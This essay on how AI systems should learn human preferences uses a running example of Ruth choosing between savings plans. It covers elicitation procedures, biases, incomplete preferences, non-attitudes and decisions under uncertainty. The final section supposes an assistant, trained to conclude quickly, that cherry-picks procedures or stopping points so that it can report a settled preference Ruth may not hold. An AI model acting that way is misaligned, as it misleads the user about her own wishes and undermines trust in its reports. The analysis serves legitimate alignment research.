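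A later method keeps several complete sets of values. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a group of reward models so that the weighted share of models ranking a reply higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. For the two plans, models with 60% of the weight would rank plan A higher. This is closer to keeping two accounts of Ruth, since each model represents a coherent view. But the method assumes that each annotator has fixed preferences, so it treats any response noise as real disagreement. And as Halpern and colleagues point out, infinitely many mixtures of views can produce the same shares, so the models need not correspond to the accounts that explain Ruth's answers.

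### Which procedures should count?

The second learner's probability of 0.73 assumes that the four procedures are a fair sample of some larger set, but a designer chose them and could easily have chosen others. Suppose the designer adds three slightly reworded copies of procedure 4, and Ruth picks plan A in three sessions out of ten under each copy. The average share falls to 0.47, and the probability that she favours plan A drops from 0.73 to about 0.39. The standard error also falls, from 0.15 to 0.10, although the copies provide almost no new information about her.

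Bernheim and Rangel raise this problem for any rule that follows a person's most common choice. An analyst can always invent more variations of a circumstance, so counting them is arbitrary. Weighting each circumstance by how often it occurs in ordinary life would be less arbitrary but might still give the wrong answer. If people usually misunderstand an investment unless they see its fees in a table, the choices they make after seeing the table deserve more weight, even if few companies provide one.

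The designer could average the near-copies first, so that they count as one procedure. But the original four procedures have a similar problem, since they use only two orders. If the designer averages over wordings and treats each order as a single observation, the shares are 0.85 and 0.35. The standard error rises to 0.25 and the probability that plan A is favoured falls to about 0.62, though two observations are too few for a reliable estimate.

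Calling the two orders a sample is also odd, because there are no others. A designer might decide that these four procedures, equally weighted, are the only ones of interest. Response noise is then the only source of error in the average, which lowers the standard error to about 0.07 and raises the probability to 0.93. Generalizability theory permits this, provided the designer says that the conclusion applies only to these four. But the result still depends on the equal weights, because plan A loses its lead if the procedures that begin with the argument for plan B receive more than 70% of the weight.

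The right weights depend on which ways of reflecting deserve to influence the conclusion, and statistics cannot determine that. But the designer can make the choice harder to manipulate by fixing the features and their weights before seeing any answers, and by asking supporters of each plan to propose procedures. The designer can also report the result under several reasonable weightings. For Ruth, the average is 0.85 if one order gets all the weight and 0.35 if the other does, so the designer should state in the report that the ranking depends on the weights.

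### Biases that every procedure shares

Suppose a language model writes all the arguments and always makes plan A sound a little better than it is, which raises Ruth's share by 0.15 under every procedure. Without that influence, the four shares would have been 0.75, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.15, and their average would have been 0.45, which favours plan B. The differences between procedures, the procedure variance and the second learner's standard error would all have been the same. In the model of an answer, a shared bias b adds to m in every answer, so the learner can estimate only m + b.

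More data do not solve this. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) lists several survey biases that persist in samples of any size, including a tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. Looking only at people whose answers stay the same does not help either. Goldin and Reck describe people choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, with one of the two as the default. Someone might choose the smaller payment under both defaults because they are impatient in a way they would reject on reflection. Goldin and Reck's method would count this as a real preference. More generally, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) observe in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that it is hard to tell whether a person is pursuing one set of preferences badly or another set well.

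Sensible design decisions can bias every procedure in the same way. In the Allais problem, Ruth's assistant keeps the ticket table on the screen in every version so that the options stay clear. If the table makes the sure-thing principle more attractive, all the procedures will lean that way, and comparing them won't reveal the bias. The designer can test for this by giving a random group the odds without the table, and can test whether the author of the arguments is biased by having a different model or a person write them. Each test varies a feature that was constant, so the feature's effect becomes part of the procedure variance, but a designer can do this only for biases that someone has thought of.

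Evidence other than choices can reveal some of the rest. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They may do this at every crossing without wanting to risk an accident, and watching where they look would reveal the mistake. Ruth's assistant could similarly ask her what each savings plan would pay in a bad year. If she gets this wrong after every procedure, her choices would be a poor guide to which plan she prefers, even if they all agreed.

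## Is there an underlying preference to be uncertain about?

A preference learner could correctly calculate the probability that Ruth favours plan A and still misdescribe her, because she may not favour either plan. Under the four procedures, she picked plan A in nine, eight, four and three sessions out of ten, and several accounts fit these figures. She may have a stable preference that she reports with error, or a preference that nobody, including her, has worked out yet. Her values may leave the two plans unranked. She may be drawing sensible conclusions from the way the assistant presents the plans. Or she may have no view and answer only because the assistant asked.

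### A stable preference reported with error

Most preference learners assume that people know what they want and sometimes choose badly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual model, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures the person's reliability. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they almost always take the better option. For two plans, the model reduces to

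ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(utility of A − utility of B),

where p is the probability of picking plan A. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero when the person picks each plan half the time.

Defenders of this account can treat errors as systematic. Bathroom scales on a sloping floor are wrong in the same direction every time, but the person standing on them still has a weight. A statistician could model Ruth's choices with one term for the order of the arguments and another for the wording. Her log-odds under the four procedures are 2.2, 1.4, −0.4 and −0.8, which average about 0.6. Order adds or subtracts about 1.2, and wording about 0.3. On this account, Ruth mildly prefers plan A, and would pick it about 64% of the time if order and wording had no effect.

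Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view. They accept that a richer noise model could fit such patterns, but object that it would put every kind of answer on a single scale. An answer that contains no information about someone's values needs different treatment from one that is informative as long as the wording stays the same.

The calculation also assumes that the neutral point lies halfway between the two orders. If hearing the case for plan B first helps Ruth understand the choice, the sessions that begin with it are the accurate ones, and she prefers plan B. Her choices can't show which assumption is right. Favouring simple explanations may not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, found that this can't even exclude the absurd possibility that a person always aims for what they least want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues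 suggest explaining errors by people's limited time and effort, which would give more weight to choices that follow longer thought. That would help a learner decide between Ruth's snap judgements and her reflective choices, but not between the two orders if she thinks equally long in both.

The account is most plausible when answers hardly change. People comparing a clearly good chatbot reply with a clearly bad one probably have stable preferences, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, and an occasional odd answer is probably a mistake.

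### A preference that nobody has worked out yet

Ruth may have a preference that she has yet to discover. In standard economic models, people can be unsure how a gamble will turn out, but never whether taking it is the right decision. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive uncertainty*, measured people's doubts about their own decisions in experiments on risky choice, beliefs and economic forecasts. People with more doubt responded less to changes in the probabilities, so their answers bunched towards the middle. For example, someone unsure how to value a gamble might price a 10% chance and a 90% chance of the same prize closer together than someone who is sure. The doubt need not be about preferences, because people may also struggle to combine the odds with the prizes.

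In *Reference Points as Information*, Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026) model how such doubt makes people sensitive to comparisons. A person may not know how much an option is worth to them but can often tell whether it is better or worse than something familiar. Suppose Ruth's belief about the value of plan A follows a bell curve centred on the value of her current account, which she knows well. If she sees that plan A is better than the account, she can rule out the lower half of the curve, and her estimate rises by √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. If the assistant had instead compared plan A with a fund she could tell was better, she would have ruled out the upper part of the curve, and her estimate would have fallen.

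The size of these effects depends on how uncertain she is. Halving the spread of the curve halves the rise, and a person who knew exactly what plan A was worth would not respond to the comparison. Dean and colleagues cite experiments by Graeber and Enke in which reducing people's uncertainty weakened the effects of comparisons.

The model explains why a comparison would move Ruth, but uncertainty alone doesn't explain an order effect. Someone who updates correctly on two pieces of information reaches the same conclusion whichever came first. For order to matter, the first argument must change what Ruth notices in the second, as query theory suggests, or she must forget part of what she heard.

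Ruth's uncertainty can also differ from the assistant's. She may know that she could never forgive herself for losing the deposit on a house, while the assistant has seen only forty choices and doesn't know why she made them. Or she may be torn between the plans while the assistant has ten years of records in which she sold every investment that fell by a fifth. A learner that stores uncertainty as a single number can't distinguish these situations, so it should also ask her how sure she is after each session. If she is sure of plan A in one order and equally sure of plan B in the other, doubt about her own values is a poor explanation of the difference, unless she is overconfident.

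### Values that leave the options unranked

Ruth may have no preference between the plans. In standard theory, a rational person's preferences are complete: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. Preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, neither is true. McKenzie and colleagues argue that the case against framing effects depends on completeness, and that similar lessons apply to procedure invariance. If Ruth's values don't rank the plans, she can pick plan A in one session and plan B in another without making a mistake in either, because neither plan was worse.

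McKenzie and colleagues find little reason to think that rationality requires completeness. Completeness would mean, for example, that everyone has an exact price for every hat, and would definitely buy the hat for a cent less and definitely refuse it for a cent more. But someone might value the hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 and have no more precise view. They argue that a theory of rational choice can't prescribe what people value or how precisely they value it.

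The hat also shows how an incomplete preference differs from indifference. If Ruth were indifferent between the plans, an extra $10 a year from plan B would make her prefer it. If the plans are unranked, she may still prefer neither, even with the extra $10. Philosophers and economists use this small-improvement test to look for incomplete preferences. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti have found that some people's preferences are incomplete.

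McKenzie and colleagues trace such gaps to two sources, imprecision, as with the hat, and conflict between values that a person has no principle for settling. Their example of conflict is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. Ruth may want her savings to grow and also want never to worry about them, and have no rule for when one aim should give way to the other. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational person in this position should be able to look at the problem from each point of view. Different descriptions might then prompt Ruth to take different points of view, and her answers would change with them. McKenzie and colleagues caution that philosophers have not settled how people should choose in such conflicts, and that it would take much more work to show that any particular framing effect arises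 this way.

A critic could reply that Ruth hasn't finished thinking. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish a case in which her values don't determine an answer from one in which they do but she can't work it out. The two can look the same from outside. If Ruth suspects that one plan is much better than the other but can't tell which, an extra $10 a year may still not settle her choice. The small-improvement test is therefore better at ruling out indifference than at proving that a preference is incomplete.

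### Presentations that carry information

Ruth could also have complete and stable preferences and still be right to answer differently. People usually choose their words for a reason, so their wording can be evidence. Speakers are more likely to call a measuring cup at its halfway line "half empty" if it was full before. McKenzie and colleagues call this information leakage, and it can also reveal a speaker's attitude. In one experiment, people playing research managers gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. When Sher and McKenzie later asked people to describe a team's record to a manager, the participants mentioned its successes more often if the team was impressive. A manager may therefore be right to read "30 successes" as a recommendation.

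Ruth might similarly assume that the assistant begins with the stronger argument, as a financial adviser might, and give that argument more weight. If the assistant tossed a coin to set the order, her inference is sensible but wrong. McKenzie and colleagues borrow the psychologist David Funder's distinction between errors, which break a rule in an artificial experiment, and mistakes, which have consequences in ordinary life. Randomising a presentation removes the information it would normally carry, so a habit that serves Ruth well elsewhere can look irrational to the designer of a test.

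The designer can check for this by telling her about the coin. If the order of the arguments then stops affecting her answers, she was probably reading the order as advice. If the order still affects them, she either didn't believe the explanation or was responding to something else.

Information leakage can't explain every effect of presentation. McKenzie and colleagues point out that it explains an effect only if the speaker's wording depends on the circumstances and those circumstances justify the listener's response. Nobody has shown this for the disease problem, where both programmes are described in terms of lives saved or both in terms of deaths. It is hard to see how wording that applies equally to both could suggest that one is better. Ambiguous wording may be part of the explanation, since the framing effect disappeared when Anton Kühberger spelled out that the certain programme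 would save 200 people and fail to save the other 400.

### Answers with no attitude behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same survey questions months apart, their answers were often only weakly related. On some issues, many people seemed to be answering at random. Ghafouri and colleagues use his term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be helpful or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of answers.

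The researchers place non-attitudes at one end of a range of four categories and test the scheme on two datasets that developers can use to train AI systems. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful various requests were. The researchers found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in PRISM where the same person had scored both. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs, and the researchers classified the 44 of those in which the two exchanges were identical.

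| Category | What produced the answer | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine greeting | 25 |
| Constructed preference | whichever considerations came to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | confusion or careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | 4 |
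| Genuine preference | a real attitude, though not fully formed | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences cautiously, fix the tasks that produced artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. A noise model that treats all 44 cases as error would not distinguish between these categories.

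The figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because they cover only scores that had already proved inconsistent. The classification also depends heavily on content. The researchers count an inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about, so their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is partly true by definition. A more independent test would offer people a "no opinion" button and record who presses it.

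It can be just as hard to tell a constructed preference from an artifact. In PluriHarms, one person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues say the two requests are equally dangerous and treat the gap as a sign of a constructed preference. But someone who knows nothing about reactors could easily read the second request as a routine question about efficiency.

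How a designer handles inconsistent answers can matter a lot. When the researchers removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts may not be better, since the scale itself may explain some of the remaining annotators' consistency. The researchers also couldn't identify inconsistent people in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained little of the differences between annotators.

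People can also choose consistently while meaning different things by the same word. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both may apply their own meaning consistently. Ruth could pick plan A under every procedure because she takes "safe" to mean that her savings never fall, while the assistant takes it to mean that they will probably last through her retirement.

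Ruth's own answers are unlikely to be pure non-attitudes, because someone answering at random would not pick plan A nine times in ten under one procedure and three times in ten under another. But someone with no opinion who goes along with whatever they hear first could produce that pattern, so it doesn't prove that the arguments engaged her values.

### What Ruth would want after ideal reflection

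Instead of looking for a preference that Ruth already has, a designer could ask what she would settle on after ideal reflection, if she knew all the relevant facts, understood every argument and made no errors of reasoning. Procedure-sensitivity would then be a sign that she had not yet reflected enough. Philosophers have developed similar theories of well-being, in which a person's good is roughly what they would want for themselves if fully informed. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable, while Fumagalli (2025), in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, supports a version of it.

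In AI research, the best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggests that a very powerful AI should be guided by what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. He defines three rough measures of how far such an extrapolation can be trusted. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

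If a coin decides which argument Ruth hears first, her extrapolated choice between the plans has a lot of spread. It has little muddle if she is content with her answer at the end of each session. She would be muddled if she regretted whichever plan she chose. Yudkowsky doesn't assume that better reflection will remove all spread. His proposed AI would leave options open where people's future decisions are unpredictable.

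Gold and List's model suggests why ideal reflection might end in different places. Even a person who considers every relevant proposition can reach opposite conclusions, depending on the order in which she considers them, if her starting dispositions are implicitly inconsistent. If she could also revise earlier conclusions, she would need a way to decide which to give up, and different ways could again lead to different answers.

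A designer might then try to identify the ideal route. Ruth could say which way of reflecting she trusts most, but her answer might also depend on the order in which she hears the arguments. Asking her after she has reflected is no better, since she may approve of whichever route she took, whether it led her to plan A or plan B. The designer could hope that most reasonable routes lead to the same answer. In the Allais problem, Ruth chose A over B in both orders, so at least that part of her answer doesn't depend on which order is ideal.

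In a review, Norlin (1995) sets out two other objections to full-information theories from the philosopher Connie Rosati. First, a fully informed version of a person may care about different things. To understand how much a tactless man's remarks hurt his friends, his ideal adviser would have to empathise with them. If the man himself lacks empathy, the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to him. Second, perhaps no single adviser can compare very different lives. Someone can try two flavours of ice cream without becoming a different person, but a life of close attention to others shapes a person differently from a life of stubborn insensitivity. To appreciate both lives, the adviser would have to change character so completely that they would have no character of their own on which to base a preference.

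Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories that require full information. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. That is closer to what an assistant could hope to learn from Ruth, and because it would change her less, she could more easily recognise the result as her own. But the result of limited reflection can also depend on the route, so Norlin's reply doesn't help with that problem.

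### Observations that could separate the accounts

To help work out which account fits Ruth, the assistant could see whether her answers converge as she hears more arguments, whether slightly improving one plan settles her choice, and what she thinks when she sees her conflicting answers side by side. The accounts suggest roughly the following results.

| Account | More arguments | Slight improvement to one plan | Seeing both answers together |
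|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference with error | answers converge | she picks that plan a little more often | she calls one answer a mistake |
| Preference not yet worked out | answers converge and she becomes surer | little change while she is unsure | she wants to think further |
| Unranked plans | answers may never converge | often no change | she accepts both |
| Information in the presentation | answers converge once she knows how the assistant chose it | she picks that plan a little more often | she defends the difference if she thought the presentation was informative |
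| No attitude | no clear pattern | no reliable change | she has no opinion |

None of the experiments on reflection described so far followed people through enough arguments to test for convergence. Ruth's answers might converge only because one side ran out of new arguments, or because a single language model wrote all the arguments and favoured the same plan throughout. If her answers had not converged after five rounds, they might still converge in the sixth.

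To test small improvements, the assistant could add $10 a year to plan B, then $100, then $1,000, and try both orders at each step. If Ruth's choice still depends on the order after plan B gains $100, she was not indifferent. Her preferences could be incomplete, or they could be complete but strongly affected by order, since an order effect worth $500 a year would outweigh a $100 improvement. Likewise, when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car by following the label, the label could have outweighed a preference or decided the choice where its preferences were incomplete.

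Ruth's view of her answers helps show whether she thinks the order should matter. Kahneman and Tversky also came to believe that people should consider both versions of a problem and decide for themselves whether the difference justifies different choices. They thought that people who show framing effects usually wish they didn't. McKenzie and colleagues object that Kahneman and Tversky offered only anecdotes for this. When Deborah Frisch asked people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said that the versions should be treated the same. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment on the same problem, people who had changed their choice rated doing so at 1.3 on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), compared with 0.1 for everyone else.

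Some of those people may have been defending what they had just done. Endorsement can also have more than one explanation, so the assistant should ask for a reason. If Ruth says that both plans seemed fine, her preference is probably incomplete. If she says that she took the first argument as a recommendation, she was using the order as information. But asking her to compare her answers is another elicitation procedure, and the wording of the question could affect her reply.

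### One probability or a set of rankings?

If the plans are unranked, a single probability can give the wrong picture of Ruth even when the learner has calculated it correctly. McKenzie and colleagues give a simple example with two attributes, which can stand for security and growth. Suppose plan A scores 5 on each, and plan B scores 4 for security and 7.5 for growth. Ruth thinks that a point of security is worth somewhere between two and three points of growth, and has no more precise view. Writing w for the value of a point of security,

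value of A − value of B = (5w + 5) − (4w + 7.5) = w − 2.5.

Plan A is better if w is above 2.5, and plan B is better if w is below 2.5. Ruth's values include both possibilities, so they don't rank the plans.

A learner that treats every w between 2 and 3 as equally likely will assign a 50% chance that plan A is better. It would assign the same chance if Ruth had an exact value of w that it hadn't yet discovered, in which case more questions would help. If plan B's growth score rises to 7.6, the difference becomes w − 2.6, and the learner assigns a 60% chance that plan B is better. As the growth score goes from 7 to 8, that chance climbs from 0 to 100%, although Ruth's values don't rank the two plans at any score in between.

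The alternative is to keep a set of rankings, one for each w from 2 to 3, and to call one plan better than another only when it ranks higher in all of them. Under this rule, plan A is better than a plan that scores 4 and 6, worse than a plan that scores 4 and 8.1, and unranked against plan B. The version of plan B with 7.6 for growth is still better than the version with 7.5, even though neither is ranked against plan A.

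Some simpler representations lose that last fact. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one in which utilities are intervals instead of single numbers. Plan B would be worth between 15.5 and 19.5, and its improved version between 15.6 and 19.6. A learner that compared only these overlapping intervals would treat the two versions as unranked, although the improved one is plainly better.

A full probability distribution over w contains the set of rankings, since the learner can look at every value with nonzero probability. It also implies that some values are more likely than others to be Ruth's. If she has an exact w, that implication can be true or false, and evidence can improve the estimate, but if she has only a range, there is no single value to estimate. In cases of value conflict, there may not even be a range. Ruth's two accounts of the Allais problem, one based on the sure-thing principle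 and the other on the value of certainty, are separate rankings, and a mixture of them may not represent anything she believes.

Using a set of rankings has drawbacks too. A wide set may leave most options unranked, which is also a weakness of Bernheim and Rangel's rule. A learner that moves freely between unranked options could also switch Ruth from plan A to plan B, and then from plan B to a plan that scores 5 for security and 4.9 for growth. Her values permit each switch, but the last plan is worse than plan A. McKenzie and colleagues note that rational choice with incomplete preferences has to take some account of past choices, so the learner would need to remember where she began. A learner that assumed a single value of w would avoid this problem.

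If Ruth calls one of her answers a mistake, or grows surer as her answers converge, a single probability is a reasonable summary because there is an underlying preference for it to be right about. If her answers stay apart, small improvements don't settle them, and she sees nothing wrong with either answer, a set of rankings fits better. The assistant usually won't know which case describes her, so it could assign a probability to each. For example, it might think there is a 30% chance that Ruth has an exact w and a 70% chance that she has only a range. There would then be a 30% chance that further questions about the exact value have a correct answer.

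## What should an AI system do while the uncertainty remains?

While the assistant works out whether Ruth prefers savings plan A or plan B, her money has to be kept somewhere, so waiting is also a decision. The assistant could act on its best guess or leave the money in her current account. It could look for an option that suits her under every interpretation of her answers. It could also ask her again using a new procedure, or tell her that her answer depends on how it asks the question.

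### The same answers, two decisions

Suppose that moving Ruth's money to plan A would leave her 10 units better off if she prefers that plan and 30 units worse off if she doesn't. Leaving the money where it is gives 0. If p is the probability that she prefers plan A, the expected value of moving is

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30,

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. A learner that pools Ruth's forty answers puts p at 0.90, so moving is worth +6 and the assistant should move the money. A learner that treats the four procedures as a sample puts p at 0.73, so moving is worth −0.8 and the assistant should leave the money alone. Ruth's answers and the payoffs are the same in both cases.

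A one-off choice like this depends only on the probability. Leaving the money alone would still be the best choice if p were 0.73 because Ruth had answered only a few noisy questions, rather than because the procedures disagreed.

The decision depends just as much on the payoffs. If Ruth could reverse a bad move within a month, she might lose 5 from a mistake instead of 30, and moving would be worth about +6 even at 0.73. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that takes such corrections into account. When simulated users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. This would work for Ruth only if she noticed the mistake. People often keep whatever is already in place, so she might stay in plan A just because the assistant had put her there.

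The value of zero assigned to doing nothing also needs checking. If inflation costs Ruth 1 unit while her money sits in the current account, moving it, at −0.8, becomes the better choice.

Keeping things as they are can mean forgoing large improvements. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, studied how the United States allocates donated hearts. They asked people to compare possible results of different allocation policies, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or better survival after surgery. About 40 questions per person were enough to estimate how much weight each person gave to each goal. Judged by the combined weights, the current policy achieved 66% of what the best policy in hindsight would have achieved, and a policy designed around the weights achieved 95%. This comparison is biased towards the new policy, because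 the same weights were used to design and score it. The researchers also assumed that each person has fixed weights and answers with limited error, so they did not test whether another way of asking would have produced different weights.

### Rules for acting cautiously

Suppose the assistant also knows of a cautious fund that would leave Ruth 2 units better off whichever plan she prefers, and that each plan would leave her 10 units better off if she prefers it and 30 units worse off if she prefers the other. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have. If the assistant moves Ruth to plan A and she prefers plan B, she ends up at −30 instead of +10, a regret of 40. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

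| Option | If Ruth prefers plan A | If Ruth prefers plan B | Expected value at 0.90 | Expected value at 0.73 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | +10 | −30 | +6 | −0.8 | 40 |
| Plan B | −30 | +10 | −26 | −19.2 | 40 |
| Current account | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cautious fund | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 8 |

Plan A has the higher expected value if the assistant is 90% sure that Ruth prefers it, but the cautious fund does if the assistant is only 73% sure. Under minimax regret, the assistant would choose the fund in both cases, and even if it were 99% sure, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. This protects Ruth when the probabilities are unreliable, but otherwise it wastes good evidence.

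A designer can limit this waste by applying the rule to a range of probabilities. Ruth's forty answers gave probabilities from about 0.62 to 0.93, depending on which procedures count as a sample. Over that range, moving to plan A is worth between −5.2 and +7.2. If the only alternative were the current account, moving would be the minimax-regret choice, because she could lose at most 5.2 in expected value by moving but miss up to 7.2 by staying. If a mistake lost her 35 instead of 30, staying would be the minimax-regret choice.

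A still more cautious rule compares only the worst outcomes. It would keep Ruth in her current account even if plan A could gain her 10 and lose her only 1. *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a paper on learning from data of unknown reliability, rejects this rule for a related reason. The worst case is always that the data contain no information, so a decision-maker following this rule would ignore the data.

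Another approach is to lower the reward for an action when annotators disagree about it, as in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026). The paper notes that many preference learners estimate their uncertainty but then treat the predicted rewards as correct when choosing actions. Lowering the reward could stop an assistant from acting rashly on a contested estimate. But disagreement about a plan is not evidence that the plan is bad, and a system that always penalises disagreement will favour bland options that nobody argues about.

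The assistant could instead act only on rankings that hold under every reading of Ruth's answers. The cautious fund beats the current account whichever plan she prefers, so the assistant can move her money into the fund without settling which plan that is. But this approach doesn't rank plan A against the fund. A designer could get a fuller ranking by treating the procedures as voters, but would then have to choose a voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three standard rules put the same three options in three different orders.

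*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can apply the unanimity rule on 4,320 tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting. A model should act if some action is acceptable under every preference the task allows. It should ask if each preference permits an acceptable action but no single action suits them all, and suggest relaxing a requirement if nothing is feasible. Half of the tasks called for action. GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on those tasks, an error rate of about 14%, compared with under 1% on the rest. Claude 5 Sonnet also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, on tasks that called for action.

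These models may have intervened too often partly because of how the researchers posed the tasks. On a separate set of matched pairs, GPT-6 Astra made both decisions correctly in 77% of pairs, and in 98% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. The tasks were also easier than Ruth's case in one respect, because each one specified which preferences were possible. A designer has to draw up that list for Ruth, and including even one far-fetched possibility that she would hate the cautious fund would be enough to block the move.

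### When is another question worth asking?

Decision theorists have had a formula for the value of a question since the 1960s. In the version that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use for AI assistants, it is

net value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking.

A question has value only if some answer would change the decision, and that depends on the source of the uncertainty. Setting aside the cautious fund, suppose the learner that treats procedures as a sample, with its probability of 0.73, is considering ten more sessions.

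Suppose the assistant repeats procedure 1, in which Ruth picked plan A nine times out of ten. If she picked it all ten times, the probability would rise only to about 0.74, and if she picked it eight times, it would fall to about 0.71. The assistant would leave the money alone either way, so those answers would be worth nothing. Repeating procedure 3 could be worth a little. If Ruth picked plan A six times out of ten there, up from four, the probability would rise to about 0.78 and moving the money would be worth +1.4.

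A new procedure could teach the assistant more than repeating an old one. If Ruth picked plan A nine times in ten under a fifth procedure, the probability would rise to about 0.86, and moving would be worth about +4.4. If she picked it three times in ten, the probability would fall to about 0.61, and the assistant would leave the money alone. If these two results are equally likely, the new procedure is worth about 2.2 before subtracting its cost. A learner that pools all the answers would miss this difference because it treats ten answers from an old procedure the same as ten from a new one.

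The new procedure should differ from the old ones in a way that matters. The order of the arguments explains most of Ruth's disagreement with herself, so changing the wording again would probably teach the assistant little. Showing her both arguments side by side might teach it more. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies a similar idea to teaching robots. The system asks about whatever the person's first instructions left unclear, and explains what to pay attention to when answering. In simulations, directing the questions this way improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. With Ruth, though, such an explanation would be another part of the procedure that could affect her answer.

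Recent systems show that weighing the value of a question can save people a lot of effort. Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, on tasks that included medical diagnosis and booking flights. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. It satisfied about half of these preferences without any example users to learn from, nearly as many as a system that always asked, with about one-eleventh as many questions. The researchers also found that ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions and gave worse answers as a result, the opposite of the error that Li and colleagues found. A designer therefore can't assume that models generally ask too much or too little.

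The simulated users had fixed preferences, so these tests can't show how the systems would handle someone like Ruth. A system that expects every question to bring it closer to the truth might keep asking her indefinitely. If there is only a 30% chance that she has a settled preference, the assistant should count only about 30% of the new procedure's value, or roughly 0.7. The sessions then wouldn't be worth running if they used up 1 unit of her time and patience.

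The assistant could also hand the decision to someone else. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard rule under which a system defers when its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of consulting them. This works well when a doctor can read a scan better than the system can. A financial adviser may know more than the assistant about the plans but not about Ruth's preference. Ruth is the obvious expert on that, but simply asking her to choose is another elicitation with its own wording and order.

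It would be more useful to tell Ruth that her choice depends mostly on which argument she hears first. She may not know this, and telling her takes little effort. She may still want the assistant to do something with her money in the meantime, so the assistant also needs a default.

### Rewards for finding agreement

So far the assistant has had no stake in the answer. Suppose its developer trains it to reach a confident conclusion in few sessions. It could then run only procedures 1 and 2, which both begin with the argument for plan A, and report, without falsifying any of her answers, that she chose plan A in 17 of 20 sessions.

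The assistant could get a similar result by choosing when to stop. Suppose it runs the four procedures in random order, records Ruth's more frequent answer under each, and stops as soon as two in a row agree. Her four answers are two As and two Bs, which can come in six orders. In four of those orders, the assistant would find two matching answers in a row and report a settled preference, twice for plan A and twice for plan B. Repeating a single procedure can mislead in the same way. If Ruth's answers were coin tosses, an assistant that kept going until one plan was five answers ahead would always reach that lead eventually, after 25 sessions on average.

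*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out the theory of this problem for systems that learn a goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child gets more reward by asking the mother, even if asking her reduces the reward by 1, because 9 is still more than 1. The child has chosen the goal by choosing whom to ask, just as the assistant can choose Ruth's answer by choosing which argument comes first.

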